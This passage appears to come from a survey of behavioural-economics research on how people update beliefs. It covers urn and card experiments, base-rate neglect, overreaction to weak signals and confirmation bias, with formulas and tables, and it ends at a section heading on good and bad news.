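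Some people may report the sample proportion as their probability. This would explain why Kahneman and Tversky's participants also ignored what the decks contained. When five sixths of deck A were a's, the median answer was 70 percent for all three samples, although the correct answer for eight a's and four b's was 99.8 percent. Marks and Clarkson found that about two in five of their participants appeared to report the sample proportion. In most other experiments, people take some account of both the sample size and the contents.

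Griffin and Tversky measured how much. They gave students twelve problems with equal priors, a fixed 60-to-40 mix and samples of 3 to 33 signals. In such problems the correct log odds are the lead of one signal over the other times a constant. The lead, in turn, is the sample size n times the lead as a share of the sample. Taking logarithms once more turns this product into a sum, which gives a regression with a separate weight for each part:

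log(log posterior odds) = a₀ + a₁ log(lead / n) + a₂ log(n)

Under Bayes' rule, a₁ and a₂ both equal 1. Griffin and Tversky reported 0.81 for the proportion and 0.31 for the sample size. When Benjamin ran the same regression on the median answers printed in their paper, he got 1.02 and 0.17. He and Griffin could not explain the difference. Both sets of estimates show that people underweight the sample size more than the proportion. The gap is larger in Benjamin's, where people use the proportion almost exactly as they should and nearly ignore the sample size.

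In Benjamin's pooled data the weights are 0.85 and 0.41. If the sample doubles while the proportion stays the same, the correct log odds double, but with a weight of 0.41 on sample size, a person's log odds rise by only a third. Benjamin found nine papers that varied only the size of a single sample, and in all nine, people underinferred more from larger samples. Phillips and Edwards, by contrast, had found that underinference did not depend on the amount of data.

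Underinference is also worse when each signal is more diagnostic, meaning that the two urns differ more. In the pooled data, c falls by about 0.1 for every ten percentage points added to the majority colour's share of the urns. The absolute probabilities may matter too. In a 1968 experiment by Beach, participants saw letters drawn from one of two decks. For one group, a certain letter made up 3 percent of one deck and 6 percent of the other. For another group, it made up 16 and 32 percent. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but people underinferred more when the letter was rare.

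A more specific hypothesis is that people draw strong inferences when a sample has exactly the same proportions as one of the urns, for example when two thirds of the draws are red and one urn is two-thirds red. Grether's 1980 experiment supported this, as did Camerer's experimental markets, in which traders overpaid for assets that paid off under the matching urn. Grether's later experiments gave mixed results. In Benjamin's pooled data, the estimated effect of an exact match was close to zero, but too imprecise to rule out an effect.

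These patterns are why Benjamin does not treat c as a fixed trait of a person.

### Why people underinfer

Psychologists have offered three main explanations for these results.

People may apply Bayes' rule correctly to wrong beliefs about samples. Someone who thinks that a mostly red urn often produces mostly blue samples should treat a mostly red sample as weak evidence. In 1968 Peterson, Du Charme and Edwards asked 24 students to judge which urn various samples had come from and to estimate how often each urn would produce each possible sample. The students' beliefs about samples of three were nearly correct. They overestimated the variation in samples of five, and overestimated it more in samples of eight. When the researchers put these mistaken beliefs into Bayes' rule, the results closely matched most of the students' judgments about the urns. Wheeler and Beach got a similar result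 with 17 people who bet on which urn a sample came from.

The studies are small, but the explanation fits the card-deck results well. If people expect the proportion of a's to vary as much in a sample of sixty as in a sample of twelve, they should draw the same conclusion from both. The explanation cannot easily account for underinference from a single chip, because people would have to think that an urn with 70 percent red chips yields a red chip on some share of draws other than 70 percent. That seems unlikely, though Benjamin knows of no experiment that has tested it.

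Edwards preferred a different explanation, which kept the name conservatism. He thought people judge each signal reasonably well but give it too little weight when they combine it with what they already believe. He therefore proposed a military information system in which people would judge how probable each report was under each hypothesis and a computer would combine those judgments. Experiments in which people supplied the signal probabilities themselves support his explanation, because people still revised their beliefs too little. But they may have been unsure of their figures or thought that the signals overlapped, and in either case a small revision could be correct. Conservatism can explain why people revise too little after a single chip, and also after large samples if combining more information is harder. It does not clearly explain why the error should be worse with more diagnostic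 signals.

Finally, people may be reluctant to hold or state beliefs close to certainty. *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference* (Du Charme, 1969) attributed conservatism to the way people answer. Benjamin describes two experiments that Du Charme published the following year, in which the signals were numbers drawn from one of two bell-shaped distributions. Participants' answers were almost exactly right when the correct probability was between about 27 and 73 percent. Outside that range they were too moderate, even after a single signal. The response scale did not force this, because participants answered in odds, which have no upper limit. Reluctance would explain why underinference is worse with larger samples and more diagnostic signals, since both tend to push the correct probability outside that range.

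Du Charme's results are difficult to reconcile with conservatism, which should shrink moderate answers as well as extreme ones. But reluctance to give extreme answers cannot fully explain the errors either, because it would produce the same response to any two problems with the same correct answer. In Griffin and Tversky's problems, 3 signals out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17 all justify 77 percent, yet the median answers were less extreme for the larger samples. Responses to a single red chip from Edwards's urn are also hard to explain on Du Charme's account, since the correct answer, 70 percent, falls within the range where his participants made no error.

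Attempts to train people suggest that underinference depends at least partly on how they report their answers. Donnell and Du Charme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and the underinference disappeared, mostly within the first ten. When the same participants then got a new kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, they overshot. They had apparently learned to give more extreme answers without learning to judge evidence better.

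Benjamin finds some support for all three explanations and thinks experiments to separate them should be a priority. The distinction matters to an observer because a person with wrong beliefs about samples would act on those beliefs, while someone who merely avoids stating extreme numbers might act with more confidence than their answers suggest.

### Neglected base rates

The best-known evidence of base-rate neglect comes from written scenarios. In one by Kahneman and Tversky, 85 percent of a city's cabs are Blue and 15 percent are Green. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 percent of the time says that the cab in a hit-and-run accident was Green. The probability that it was Green is 41 percent. When Bar-Hillel put the problem to high-school graduates, 36 percent answered 80 percent, which ignores the base rate. Only about one in ten came close to the correct answer.

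Bar-Hillel argued that people rank information by how relevant it seems and set aside whatever seems less relevant. In the cab problem, people neglect the base rate much less if they are told that Blue cabs are involved in 85 percent of the accidents, which makes the figure sound like a fact about the drivers. The neglect also largely disappears if the witness only heard an intercom, and 80 percent of Green cabs and 20 percent of Blue cabs have intercoms, so that both pieces of information are general statistics about cabs. Like c, d depends on the problem. Training people and wording the problem in frequencies both reduce base-rate neglect, but reviews of the research conclude that neither eliminates it.

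People use a base rate when they have no other information. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that a group of 100 people contained either 30 engineers and 70 lawyers or the reverse. Participants gave the correct base rate when asked about a member of the group without any description. Another version described a man as able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues, which gave no information about his profession. The median answer was 50 percent for both base rates. Several later studies found the same with uninformative descriptions, but others found that people kept to the base rate.

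### Evidence that weakens a belief

If people discount their prior beliefs when they receive new information, even supporting evidence can leave them less confident, as the exponent rule predicts when d is below 1. The stronger the belief, the more evidence it takes to maintain it. With Benjamin's average exponents of 0.70 for single draws and 0.60 for priors, a person who is 90 percent confident becomes more confident only if a signal favours their view by more than 3.5 to 1.

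Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment gives the most detailed evidence for this moderation effect. The table uses figures that Benjamin and colleagues compiled to compare people who started from even odds with people who had a 90 percent prior that the coin favoured heads.

| Heads in ten spins | Correct, 50% prior | Median answer | Correct, 90% prior | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 90% | 60% |
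| 6 | 69% | 60% | 95% | 70% |
| 7 | 84% | 70% | 98% | 85% |
| 8 | 92% | 80% | 99% | 93% |
| 9 | 96% | 90% | 99.6% | 99% |

Six or seven heads should have made people with the 90 percent prior more confident, but their median answers fell to 70 and 85 percent. Only eight or more heads raised them above 90. Those who started from even odds gave median answers equal to the percentage of heads, as they would if they were just reporting it.

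The table gives another reason to doubt that reluctance is the sole explanation. Nine heads with a 50 percent prior and six heads with a 90 percent prior both justify an answer of about 95 percent. The median answers were 90 and 70 percent, so people were much less confident when most of their certainty should have come from the prior.

The fitted d ranges from 0.18 to 0.90 across these conditions for people with the 90 percent prior. Benjamin and colleagues warn against taking the individual values too seriously because they are based on medians and have no standard errors.

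Troutman and Shanteau ran a purer test in 1977. After two informative beads, participants were on average 69.9 percent confident about which of two boxes was in use. The experimenter then drew a sample of no beads and asked them to update again. Their average confidence fell to 66.9 percent, a small drop but three times its standard error. Being asked to reconsider may by itself weaken a belief slightly.

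Base-rate neglect makes people less certain on average, but it also makes their beliefs move more. In the cab problem, it moves people from a prior of 15 percent to a belief of 80 percent, but when the evidence agrees with the prior, it leaves them less certain than they should be. In nearly all the textbook examples, the evidence conflicts with the prior, which may be why base-rate neglect has a reputation for making people jump to conclusions.

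### Irrelevant clues in a detective story

Real evidence usually comes mixed with irrelevant details. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such details on 379 people at the University of Siena. In the main version, participants read about a series of thefts with two suspects, then saw ten clues and stated a probability after each, earning more the closer they were to the truth. They knew that each clue would name the thief with a probability of 45 percent, the innocent suspect with 30 percent, and neither with 25 percent. A clue that named neither suspect, such as one saying that a stolen item was an antique necklace, should therefore not have changed the probability they stated.

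A second group read the same story, but instead of the irrelevant clues they got a message saying there was no new information. A third group saw coloured balls drawn with the same probabilities, where white balls were the uninformative signal.

| | Irrelevant clues | "No information" messages | Coloured balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after an uninformative signal | 14 points | 5 points | 10 points |
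| Participants whose answers best fit a reset to 50% | 37% | 9% | 22% |
| c | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| d | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.62 |

After an irrelevant clue, many participants returned to exactly 50 percent, sometimes from a very confident belief. The second row of the table counts people who otherwise updated gradually on informative clues. When the next informative clue came, people who had reset seemed on average to update from 50 percent rather than from their earlier belief.

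The two versions of the story clearly differed. In most conditions where the evidence so far favoured one suspect, resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common with irrelevant clues than with messages saying there was no news. The difference between the story and the coloured balls is less certain. More people fit the reset pattern in the story, but the difference in how often resets occurred was not statistically significant at any balance of evidence.

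Albertazzi and colleagues do not know why people choose exactly 50 percent. One possibility they raise is caution about an uncertain situation, since an answer of 50 percent earns 75 points whoever is guilty. Whatever the cause, the resets suggest that an average d of about 0.6 could describe either a group in which everyone discounts their prior by the same amount or a mixed group in which some people keep their prior and others sometimes discard it. The two groups would behave quite differently after an irrelevant remark.

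Resets can delay someone who has to be confident before acting. In a simulation, Albertazzi and colleagues gave agents the reset rates from the experiment and had them respond to informative signals by Bayes' rule. The median agent needed 42 signals to become 95 percent sure of either suspect with the "no information" messages and 74 with the irrelevant clues, compared with 40 for an agent who never reset.

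Participants overreacted to the informative clues, whereas most urn experiments have found underreaction. In the table, c is the estimated response to a clue divided by the correct response, and all its values are well above 1. Starting from even odds, one clue against a suspect should raise the probability of guilt to 60 percent. The estimates imply 71 percent in the story with irrelevant clues and 66 percent with coloured balls. These signals were weak, favouring one suspect by only 3 to 2, and Edwards's participants also overreacted when each observation was very ambiguous.

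## When people react too much to evidence

The clues in the Siena detective story were about as weak as any signals in the older research. In the experiments with two mirror-image containers that Benjamin surveyed, a single draw always pointed to the right container at least 60 percent of the time, so those experiments could not have shown whether people overreact to weaker signals. Benjamin found that underinference grows as signals become more accurate, which left open the possibility that people overreact to very weak ones.

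### A rule for weak and strong signals

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 online participants single cards from one of two equally likely decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so participants couldn't easily calculate the right answer and had no obvious round number to guess. The cards came in 16 strengths, with the weakest pointing to the right deck 50.5 percent of the time and the strongest 95.3 percent. Participants treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong as they were.

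A power rule fits these answers well. If S is the size of a signal's log likelihood ratio, then on average

perceived strength = k × S^β

with k = 0.88 and β = 0.76. A card with an accuracy of 55 percent has an S of log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. The rule turns this into 0.26, which gives a belief of 56 percent. A card with an accuracy of 90 percent has an S of 2.20, which becomes 1.60, or a belief of 83 percent. The two errors cancel out at an accuracy of 64 percent.

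| Accuracy of the card (the correct belief) | Belief under the rule | Implied c |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 52% | 1.9 |
| 55% | 56% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 61% | 1.1 |
| 70% | 68% | 0.92 |
| 80% | 76% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 83% | 0.73 |
| 95% | 88% | 0.68 |

The evidence weight c therefore falls as signals get stronger. The overreaction to any one weak card is at most about 1.5 percentage points, but it can add up. Ten cards in a row that favour the same deck, each 55 percent accurate, justify a belief of 88 percent. Applying the rule to each card in turn would give 93 percent, while applying it once to the combined evidence would give only 82 percent.

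When both decks had the same mix, which made the card uninformative, 96 percent of answers were exactly 50 percent, so participants did not simply feel obliged to change their minds.

Augenblick and colleagues think people usually know which way a signal points but have only a rough idea of its strength. Someone with no idea at all would treat every signal as moderately strong, and would therefore overreact to weak ones and underreact to strong ones. Someone with a rough estimate does the same to a lesser degree, by shading the estimate toward an ordinary strength. If the logarithms of the true strengths and of the estimates follow bell curves, sensible shading produces the power rule exactly, and β is

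variance of log strengths / (variance of log strengths + variance of estimation errors)

A β of 0.76 means that the errors vary a little under a third as much as the strengths do. If people are also unsure which way a signal points, they react less, and the theory generally predicts underinference.

The pattern should then be stronger in people whose estimates are less precise. It was stronger in people whose answers varied more, in those who did worse on a short test of resisting intuitive wrong answers, and in the early rounds. It also seemed stronger in people who said they were less certain, though this link was statistically weaker. In a March 2023 version of their paper, Augenblick and colleagues argue that people misjudge the signal rather than probabilities in general. What people inferred from a card did not systematically change when its probability under one of the hypotheses was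 near 50 percent.

A follow-up with another 500 people also varied the prior. The estimates were 0.89 for k and 0.61 for β, with the switch at 68 percent. Augenblick and colleagues found that people neglected base rates when signals were strong but not when they were weak.

They then gave 500 basketball fans a less artificial task. The fans learned a team's chance of winning at some point in a game, then saw whether the next shot went in and estimated the new chance. A basket late in a game is much stronger evidence about the result than an early one. Compared with a calculator based on past games, the fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the right weight and fourth-quarter events less than two thirds of it. Here k was 0.40 and β was 0.41, so the switch came at a strength equivalent to an accuracy of 55 percent, compared with 64 percent in the card experiment. The ordinary strength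 toward which people shade therefore depends on the setting, and the theory does not specify it in advance.

The bias also affects which evidence people seek. When participants in the first experiment could buy cards before guessing, they bought more weak cards and fewer strong ones than would have maximized their profit. An observer who assumed they knew what each card was worth might conclude that they enjoyed weak evidence for its own sake.

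### Testing beliefs without knowing the signals

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know how far a belief should have moved. Augenblick and colleagues get round this with a property that all Bayesian beliefs have, whatever the signals were. They define movement as the squared change in a probability, added up over time, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For a Bayesian,

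expected movement = expected reduction in uncertainty

The equation holds because a Bayesian's possible posteriors average out to the prior. Intuitively, someone whose beliefs keep moving should be learning something.

Suppose a team has a 60 percent chance of winning from its current position. A fan who believes this has an uncertainty of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, which will fall to zero when the game ends. The fan's belief will rise by 0.4 if the team wins or fall by 0.6 if it loses. Movement is the square of this change, so the expected movement is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36, which is also 0.24. A fan who overreacted to the last basket and says 75 percent has an uncertainty of 0.19 but an expected movement of 0.26, which is too much. A fan who underreacted and says 55 percent has an uncertainty of 0.248 and an expected movement of 0.243, which is slightly too little.

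Researchers cannot see how strong real-world signals are, so Augenblick and colleagues used the time left until the outcome as a proxy, since news is usually more informative when the outcome is near. If people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, their beliefs should move too much early on and too little near the end.

They found this in over 5 million bets on about 260,000 games in five sports, made on the Betfair exchange between 2006 and 2014. In basketball, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where it did in the experiment with fans. They also split the games into 24 time windows and regressed average movement on the average reduction in uncertainty. Bayesian beliefs would give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, but the intercepts ranged from 0.0009 to 0.0026 and the slopes from 0.81 to 0.95. An intercept of 0.0018 equals the movement of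 a belief that rises three percentage points and falls back, with nothing learned.

Stock options gave a similar result. An option on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is in effect a bet on the index's value on a fixed date, so the prices of many options together imply a probability for each range of values. Across 955 expiry dates between 1996 and 2018, these probabilities moved too much until about ten trading days before expiry. With an adjustment for investors' attitudes to risk, the intercept was 0.0060 and the slope 0.73.

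These results show that the pattern holds when real money is at stake, but they are weaker evidence about individuals. An investor may pay extra for an option that pays out in a crash because money would be especially useful then, not because a crash seems likely. Augenblick and colleagues tried dozens of adjustments for this, which made almost no difference. A harder problem is that a price combines the views of whoever is trading. They assume that the relation between prices and individual beliefs stays the same as the outcome approaches, which may not hold if different people trade in the last minutes. Base-rate neglect can also cause excess movement, even when people read each signal correctly.

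A group's average forecast can underreact to new information even when its members overreact. Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo (2025) found this in a forecasting experiment reported in *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction*. They gave each participant a different private signal, and the average forecast underreacted because no one could see the others' signals.

### More than two hypotheses

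Most experiments on updating have given people two hypotheses. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, gave each of 3,856 online participants between two and eleven hypotheses, each represented by a bag of 100 red and blue balls. Participants knew what every bag contained, saw one ball and estimated the probability that it came from each bag. Ba and colleagues used these answers to calculate the share of red balls each person now expected, then compared the change in that share with the correct change.

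People underreacted in nearly every version of the problem with two equally likely bags. With three bags, most people overreacted, whatever the accuracy of the signal. The overreaction was greater with five bags than with four, and greatest with eleven. It shrank as the signal became more accurate, in line with the card experiments. Ba and colleagues also found slight overreaction in the two-bag problem when the signal was only 51 percent accurate.

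They explain this with a model in two stages. People cannot attend fully to every bag, so they concentrate on the ones most representative of what they saw, meaning those that make it unusually likely. For a red ball, this is the bag with the most red. In the model, each bag's probability of producing the ball is raised to the power 1 + θ, as if the person had seen the ball more than once. People then process this distorted picture imprecisely, which pulls their answer toward equal probabilities for all the bags:

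belief = λ × distorted posterior + (1 − λ) × equal probabilities

The first stage is the exponent rule with c above 1. The second resembles the linear rule, except that it pulls beliefs toward an even split rather than toward the prior. Ba and colleagues estimated θ at 0.85 and λ at 0.70. The table applies these values to five equally likely bags after a red ball is drawn.

| Red balls in the bag | Correct probability | After the first stage | After both stages |
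|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 36% | 47% | 39% |
| 70 | 28% | 30% | 27% |
| 50 | 20% | 16% | 17% |
| 30 | 12% | 6% | 10% |
| 10 | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The expected share of red balls should rise from 50 to 66 percent, and in the model it rises very slightly further. If the only possible bags were those with 90 and 10 red balls, it should rise to 82 percent but would reach only 77. Adding the three middle bags turns underreaction into overreaction because the person pays little attention to them, even though they account for much of the correct probability.

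In the table, the person gives too much probability to both the most and the least likely bag. Representativeness alone would lower the probability of the bag with 10 red balls, and imprecision alone would lower that of the bag with 90. Ba and colleagues found the combined pattern in their data. In simple problems, their model captured all of the predictable variation in people's answers with imprecision alone. In complex problems, it captured 36 percent with imprecision alone and 92 percent with both stages.

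The average estimates do not fit every problem. For two bags with 70 and 30 red balls, they predict that someone who sees a red ball drawn will be 73 percent sure it came from the bag with more red balls. The correct answer is 70 percent, so the estimates predict a slight overreaction, but people generally underreacted in problems with two bags. The estimates are more useful for showing how the mechanism works than for predicting a particular answer.

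Further tests support the role of attention. When Ba and colleagues made it harder for participants to concentrate, overreaction increased, and they estimated that a larger θ accounted for this. In a five-bag problem they designed to draw attention to a more or less random bag, people underreacted on average. Having many hypotheses therefore leads to overreaction only if the hypotheses also differ. Phillips and Edwards used ten bags with only two compositions, and their participants underreacted.

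People's reactions also depend on how surprising the evidence is. When one of two bags had a prior probability of 70 percent, people overreacted to a ball that pointed to the other bag, unless the ball was very strong evidence. They underreacted to a ball that supported the likelier bag, and if it was weak evidence, they often became less confident in that bag, as people who neglect base rates do. In the model, this results from the pull toward equal probabilities.

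### Neglecting several features at once

The card experiments varied one thing, the mix of suits. In most real situations, the strength of a signal depends on several features. Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, argue that people start from an idea of what each feature is usually like and adjust it only as far as they pay attention:

perceived feature = α × actual feature + (1 − α) × usual value

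If people neglect one feature, they overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, as in the card experiments. If they neglect several, they can overreact to both.

*Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting* (Bastianello and Imas, 2025) describes an experiment in which some participants judged whether a firm was good or bad and others forecast its profits. Over 12 rounds, the experiment varied the size of the latest surprise in profits and the persistence of profits (0.1, 0.5 or 0.9), which is the share of a surprise that carries over into the next month.

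When profits are more persistent, a surprise matters more to a forecaster, because more of it will last. But it is weaker evidence about whether the firm is good, because profits in any month then depend mostly on the month before and only a little on the firm's quality. In both tasks, people overreacted when the level of persistence made the signal weak and underreacted when it made the signal strong.

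Forecasters gave actual persistence an attention weight of 0.4 and put the remaining 0.6 on an assumed value of 0.9. When persistence was really 0.1, they would have perceived it as 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.58. Leaving aside what a surprise implies about the firm's long-run average, if profits come in $100 higher than expected, the forecast for next month should rise by $10, but these forecasters would raise it by $58. After a $20 surprise, they would raise it by about $12 instead of $2. They overreact both times, and by more dollars after the larger surprise, although it is the stronger signal. An observer could therefore mistake their insensitivity to how long a surprise will last for oversensitivity to its size.

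Participants who judged the firm's quality appeared to ignore persistence and treat it as about 0.6 in every round. Extra questions about persistence made people respond more to it but less to the size of the surprise, as one would expect if attention is limited.

### Inferring a cause and forecasting an outcome

Professional forecasters and investors often overreact to news, while participants in urn experiments usually underreact. A similar difference appears even when the people and the setting are the same. In *The inference-forecast gap in belief updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2026), participants underreacted to signals when they inferred an underlying state, but overreacted to the same signals when they revised a forecast of a future outcome.

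A Bayesian uses the inference about which urn was chosen to forecast the next draw. After one red chip from one of Edwards's urns, the probability that it is the mostly red urn is 70 percent, so the probability that the next chip from the same urn will be red is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58 percent. Someone who underreacts and puts the probability of the mostly red urn at 64 percent should put the probability of another red chip at about 56 percent. If they say 65 percent instead, their forecast is too high even though their inference was too cautious, so no single value of c can describe both answers.

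Fan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to people using different simplifying heuristics in the two tasks, rather than working out a forecast from their beliefs about the state. Bastianello and Imas offer a related explanation. Their participants associated inference problems with coin flips and forecasting problems with companies, so they started the two kinds of problem with different assumptions about persistence.

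A check by Ba and colleagues suggests that the gap depends on how people approach the question. When they asked some participants directly for the expected number of red balls, instead of a probability for each bag, the results did not change significantly. But they had told these participants to consider every bag first, which people making ordinary forecasts may not do.

The gap is a problem for anyone who measures beliefs to explain actions. A person who bets on the next chip is acting on a forecast of that chip. An observer who had asked them only about the urn would expect a cautious bet, and might mistake a bold one for a love of gambling.

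### Diagnostic expectations

A rival theory, called diagnostic expectations, makes overreaction the general rule. It starts from the same idea of representativeness as Ba and colleagues' first stage. People asked about hair colour in Ireland overestimate the share of redheads, because red hair is more common there than elsewhere. In the same way, good news brings to mind the outcomes it has made more likely, and people give these too much weight. For a forecast of x, Duffy and colleagues write the theory as

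diagnostic forecast = new rational forecast + θ × (new rational forecast − old rational forecast)

If good news should raise a profit forecast from $100 to $110 and θ is 0.6, the person forecasts $116.

With two hypotheses, this kind of exaggeration amounts to a constant c of 1 + θ, so people would overinfer from every signal. But people underreact to strong cards and in two-bag problems, which suggests that exaggeration isn't a complete explanation, so Ba and colleagues add imprecision. Imprecision alone doesn't easily explain why people overreact when there are three or more bags.

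Duffy and colleagues tested the theory in a case where it predicts no overreaction. If a series has no persistence, its current value doesn't help predict the next one, so the rational forecast of the next value stays the same and there is no change to exaggerate. Participants forecast the current and next values of a series for 40 periods, with a persistence of either 0 or 0.6. They knew the formula behind the series and its exact parameters. Some also received a noisy private signal of the current value before forecasting it.

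People overreacted even when persistence was zero, with or without private signals. Most acted as if the series were more persistent than they knew it to be. This exaggerated persistence explained the overreaction of 80 percent of those who overreacted, in some cases together with overconfidence in the private signal, and overconfidence alone explained that of another 13 percent. This fits Bastianello and Imas's view that people start by assuming high persistence and adjust too little, and it suggests that telling them the true figure is not enough to correct the error.

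Duffy and colleagues also compared the theories using US data on consumption and productivity. A model in which people overestimate how long changes in productivity will last fitted the data better than diagnostic expectations, overconfidence or rational learning. People who expect good times to last have reason to spend more now, and an observer who assumed their forecasts were correct could mistake the extra spending for impatience.

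## How existing convictions and wishes bias updating

In the card experiments, the weight people gave a signal depended on its strength, but it may also depend on which side the signal supports. Confirmation bias here means giving more weight to signals that agree with what one already believes, though psychologists also use the term for biases in how people search for and remember evidence. Optimistic updating means giving more weight to good news than to bad.

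### A weight that depends on the current belief

Benjamin treats confirmation bias as a change in the evidence weight c. The weight is higher for signals that favour the hypothesis a person already thinks more likely, lower for signals that favour the other hypothesis, and may take a third value when the person is undecided. Some economists use the term for a prior weight d above 1, but that is a different error because it exaggerates the old belief after every signal, even an uninformative one.

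Suppose a person gives signals a weight of 0.7 when undecided, 0.9 when the signals confirm their belief and 0.5 when they oppose it. This person draws a red chip and then a blue one from one of Edwards's two urns. After the red chip, their confidence that the urn is the mostly red one rises from 50 to 64 percent. The blue chip should bring it back to 50 percent, but it falls only to 54 percent.

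That calculation assumes no base-rate neglect (d = 1). If the person also neglects base rates, with a d of 0.6, they end at 48 percent, and a researcher who saw only the final answer would find almost no bias. The two errors often work against each other. Benjamin guesses that confirmation bias has the larger effect when beliefs are near 50 percent and base-rate neglect has the larger effect when they are extreme, but he knew of no experiment on how they interact.

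### Rabin and Schrag's model

In 1999 the economists Rabin and Schrag proposed a model in which people sometimes misread evidence. The agent starts with even odds and sees a series of signals, each pointing to the truth with probability θ. An undecided agent reads every signal correctly. When the agent leans one way, it still reads supporting signals correctly but mistakes an opposing signal for a supporting one with probability q. The agent doesn't know about these mistakes and applies Bayes' rule to the signals as perceived.

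Suppose q is 0.5 and the chips drawn from Edwards's urn are blue, red, red, red. A Bayesian would be 84 percent sure that the urn is the mostly red one. The agent reads the first chip correctly and leans toward the mostly blue urn, so it has a 50 percent chance of misreading the second chip as blue. If it reads that chip correctly, it has counted one chip of each color and no longer leans either way, so it reads the last two correctly as well. If it misreads the second chip, it leans further toward the mostly blue urn and may also misread the third and fourth.

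| What the agent perceives | Probability | Belief in the mostly red urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 blue, 3 red | 50% | 84% |
| 2 blue, 2 red | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 blue, 1 red | 25% | 16% |
| 4 blue | 12.5% | 3% |

After drawing three red chips out of four, the agent favours the mostly blue urn more than a third of the time. If the blue chip had come last, the agent would have finished at either 84 or 97 percent. Early signals therefore matter most, which could explain why the first signals count for more than the middle ones in some experiments.

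More evidence may not correct the error. While an agent favours the mostly blue urn, and the urn is really mostly red, 30 percent of the chips are blue and the agent misreads half of the other 70 percent. The agent therefore perceives blue 65 percent of the time, and on average grows more confident with each draw. With these numbers, about 19 percent of agents eventually become certain of the wrong urn. If the urns were 60-40 instead of 70-30, about 34 percent would. The trap exists only if

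q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

which is 29 percent for the 70-30 urns and 17 percent for the 60-40 ones. An agent who misreads less often than that will find the truth in the end.

The model also implies that an observer who knows about the agent's bias can draw the opposite conclusion from the agent's report. Suppose the agent reports seeing red, red, red, blue, blue, and is therefore 70 percent confident that the urn is mostly red. The two blues must be genuine, because someone who leans toward red never mistakes red for blue. The first red must be genuine too, but the second and third could be misread blues. The observer should therefore put the chance that the urn is mostly red at only 42 percent. Benjamin regards such reversals as striking but very unlikely, and this particular report would come up only about once in 75 runs.

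The model's agent sometimes misreads a signal that opposes its belief as one that supports it, though nobody supposes that people literally see blue chips as red. Some participants in urn experiments become more confident after a single opposing signal, as the model predicts. However, the model cannot explain why some also overreact to supporting signals, because its agent gives every perceived signal its correct weight.

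Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. Pouget, Sauvagnat and Villeneuve applied the model to financial markets and tested its predictions on analysts' forecasts of company earnings. As predicted, analysts were less likely to revise a forecast in the direction of the latest earnings surprise if earlier surprises had been in the opposite direction.

### Polarised readers and stubborn gamblers

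The best-known evidence for confirmation bias comes from a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper with 24 supporters and 24 opponents of capital punishment. The participants read about one study that found the death penalty deters crime and another that found the opposite. After reading a brief summary of each study's result, both groups said they had moved toward its conclusion. They then read a detailed account of the study, with criticisms and rebuttals. Those who had disagreed with the conclusion returned to their old view and pointed out flaws, while those who had agreed found the study convincing. After reading about both studies, both sides said their views had become more extreme.

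Researchers have also found this polarisation on other subjects, but not always. Critics point out that it appears when participants report how much their views have changed, but not when researchers compare their views before and after.

Polarisation can also be consistent with Bayes' rule. Benoît and Dubra show how this can happen if people differ on a side issue that affects how they interpret the evidence. For example, someone who has long thought that researchers who reach right-wing conclusions are less honest will have discounted earlier studies in favour of the death penalty. That person is more likely to already oppose it, and has a reason to discount the next such study too.

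Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, offer a model in which polarisation involves a mistake. People use their existing beliefs to interpret an ambiguous signal, then update on that interpretation as if it were the evidence, so they use their prior twice. Suppose two people are 60 and 40 percent sure that a policy works, and both read a report that supports neither side. Each treats the report as evidence favouring their own view by 7 to 3. The first rises to 78 percent and the second falls to 22. Fryer and colleagues tested the model online by asking people to interpret summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty.

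Researchers can rule out differences in background by assigning the initial belief at random, as Darley and Gross did in 1983. They told some participants that a nine-year-old girl came from a rich family and others that she came from a poor one, then showed everyone a video of her and asked them to rate her academic skills. The two groups' ratings moved further apart after the video.

Urn experiments leave less room for different interpretations of the evidence, but they may understate the bias, which is probably stronger when evidence is ambiguous. Pitz, Downing and Reinhold ran the first such test in 1967, with 30 participants and signals that were 60, 70 or 80 percent accurate. Participants generally updated too little, but the shortfall was smaller when a signal supported the hypothesis they favoured. After a single opposing signal, many did not change their answer or moved it the wrong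 way. Two follow-ups by Pitz found the same pattern. Du Charme and Peterson found the opposite when the signals were numbers drawn from bell-shaped distributions.

Economists have tested for confirmation bias in three experiments that showed participants signals one at a time. Charness and Dave paid participants for accuracy and showed them six signals, each 70 percent accurate. Participants inferred too little from the signals when they were undecided, but too much from signals that confirmed their belief. The other two experiments, designed mainly to study responses to good and bad news, found no confirmation bias.

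Pitz and his co-authors suggested that a single opposing signal may not seem to contradict a belief. Someone who is fairly sure that a bag is 80 percent red expects a blue chip now and then, so when one appears they see no reason to change their mind. Their mistake is to ask only whether the chip fits the hypothesis they favour, not whether it fits the alternative better.

The bias may also arise because people dislike going back on an answer. In a later experiment by Pitz, it almost vanished when participants could no longer see their previous answer, or when they answered only at the end. However, Beach and Wise found that people who answered after every signal reached virtually the same final beliefs as people who answered once. If commitment does play a part, repeatedly asking people for their beliefs could create some of the bias researchers want to measure.

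### Separate weights for good and bad news

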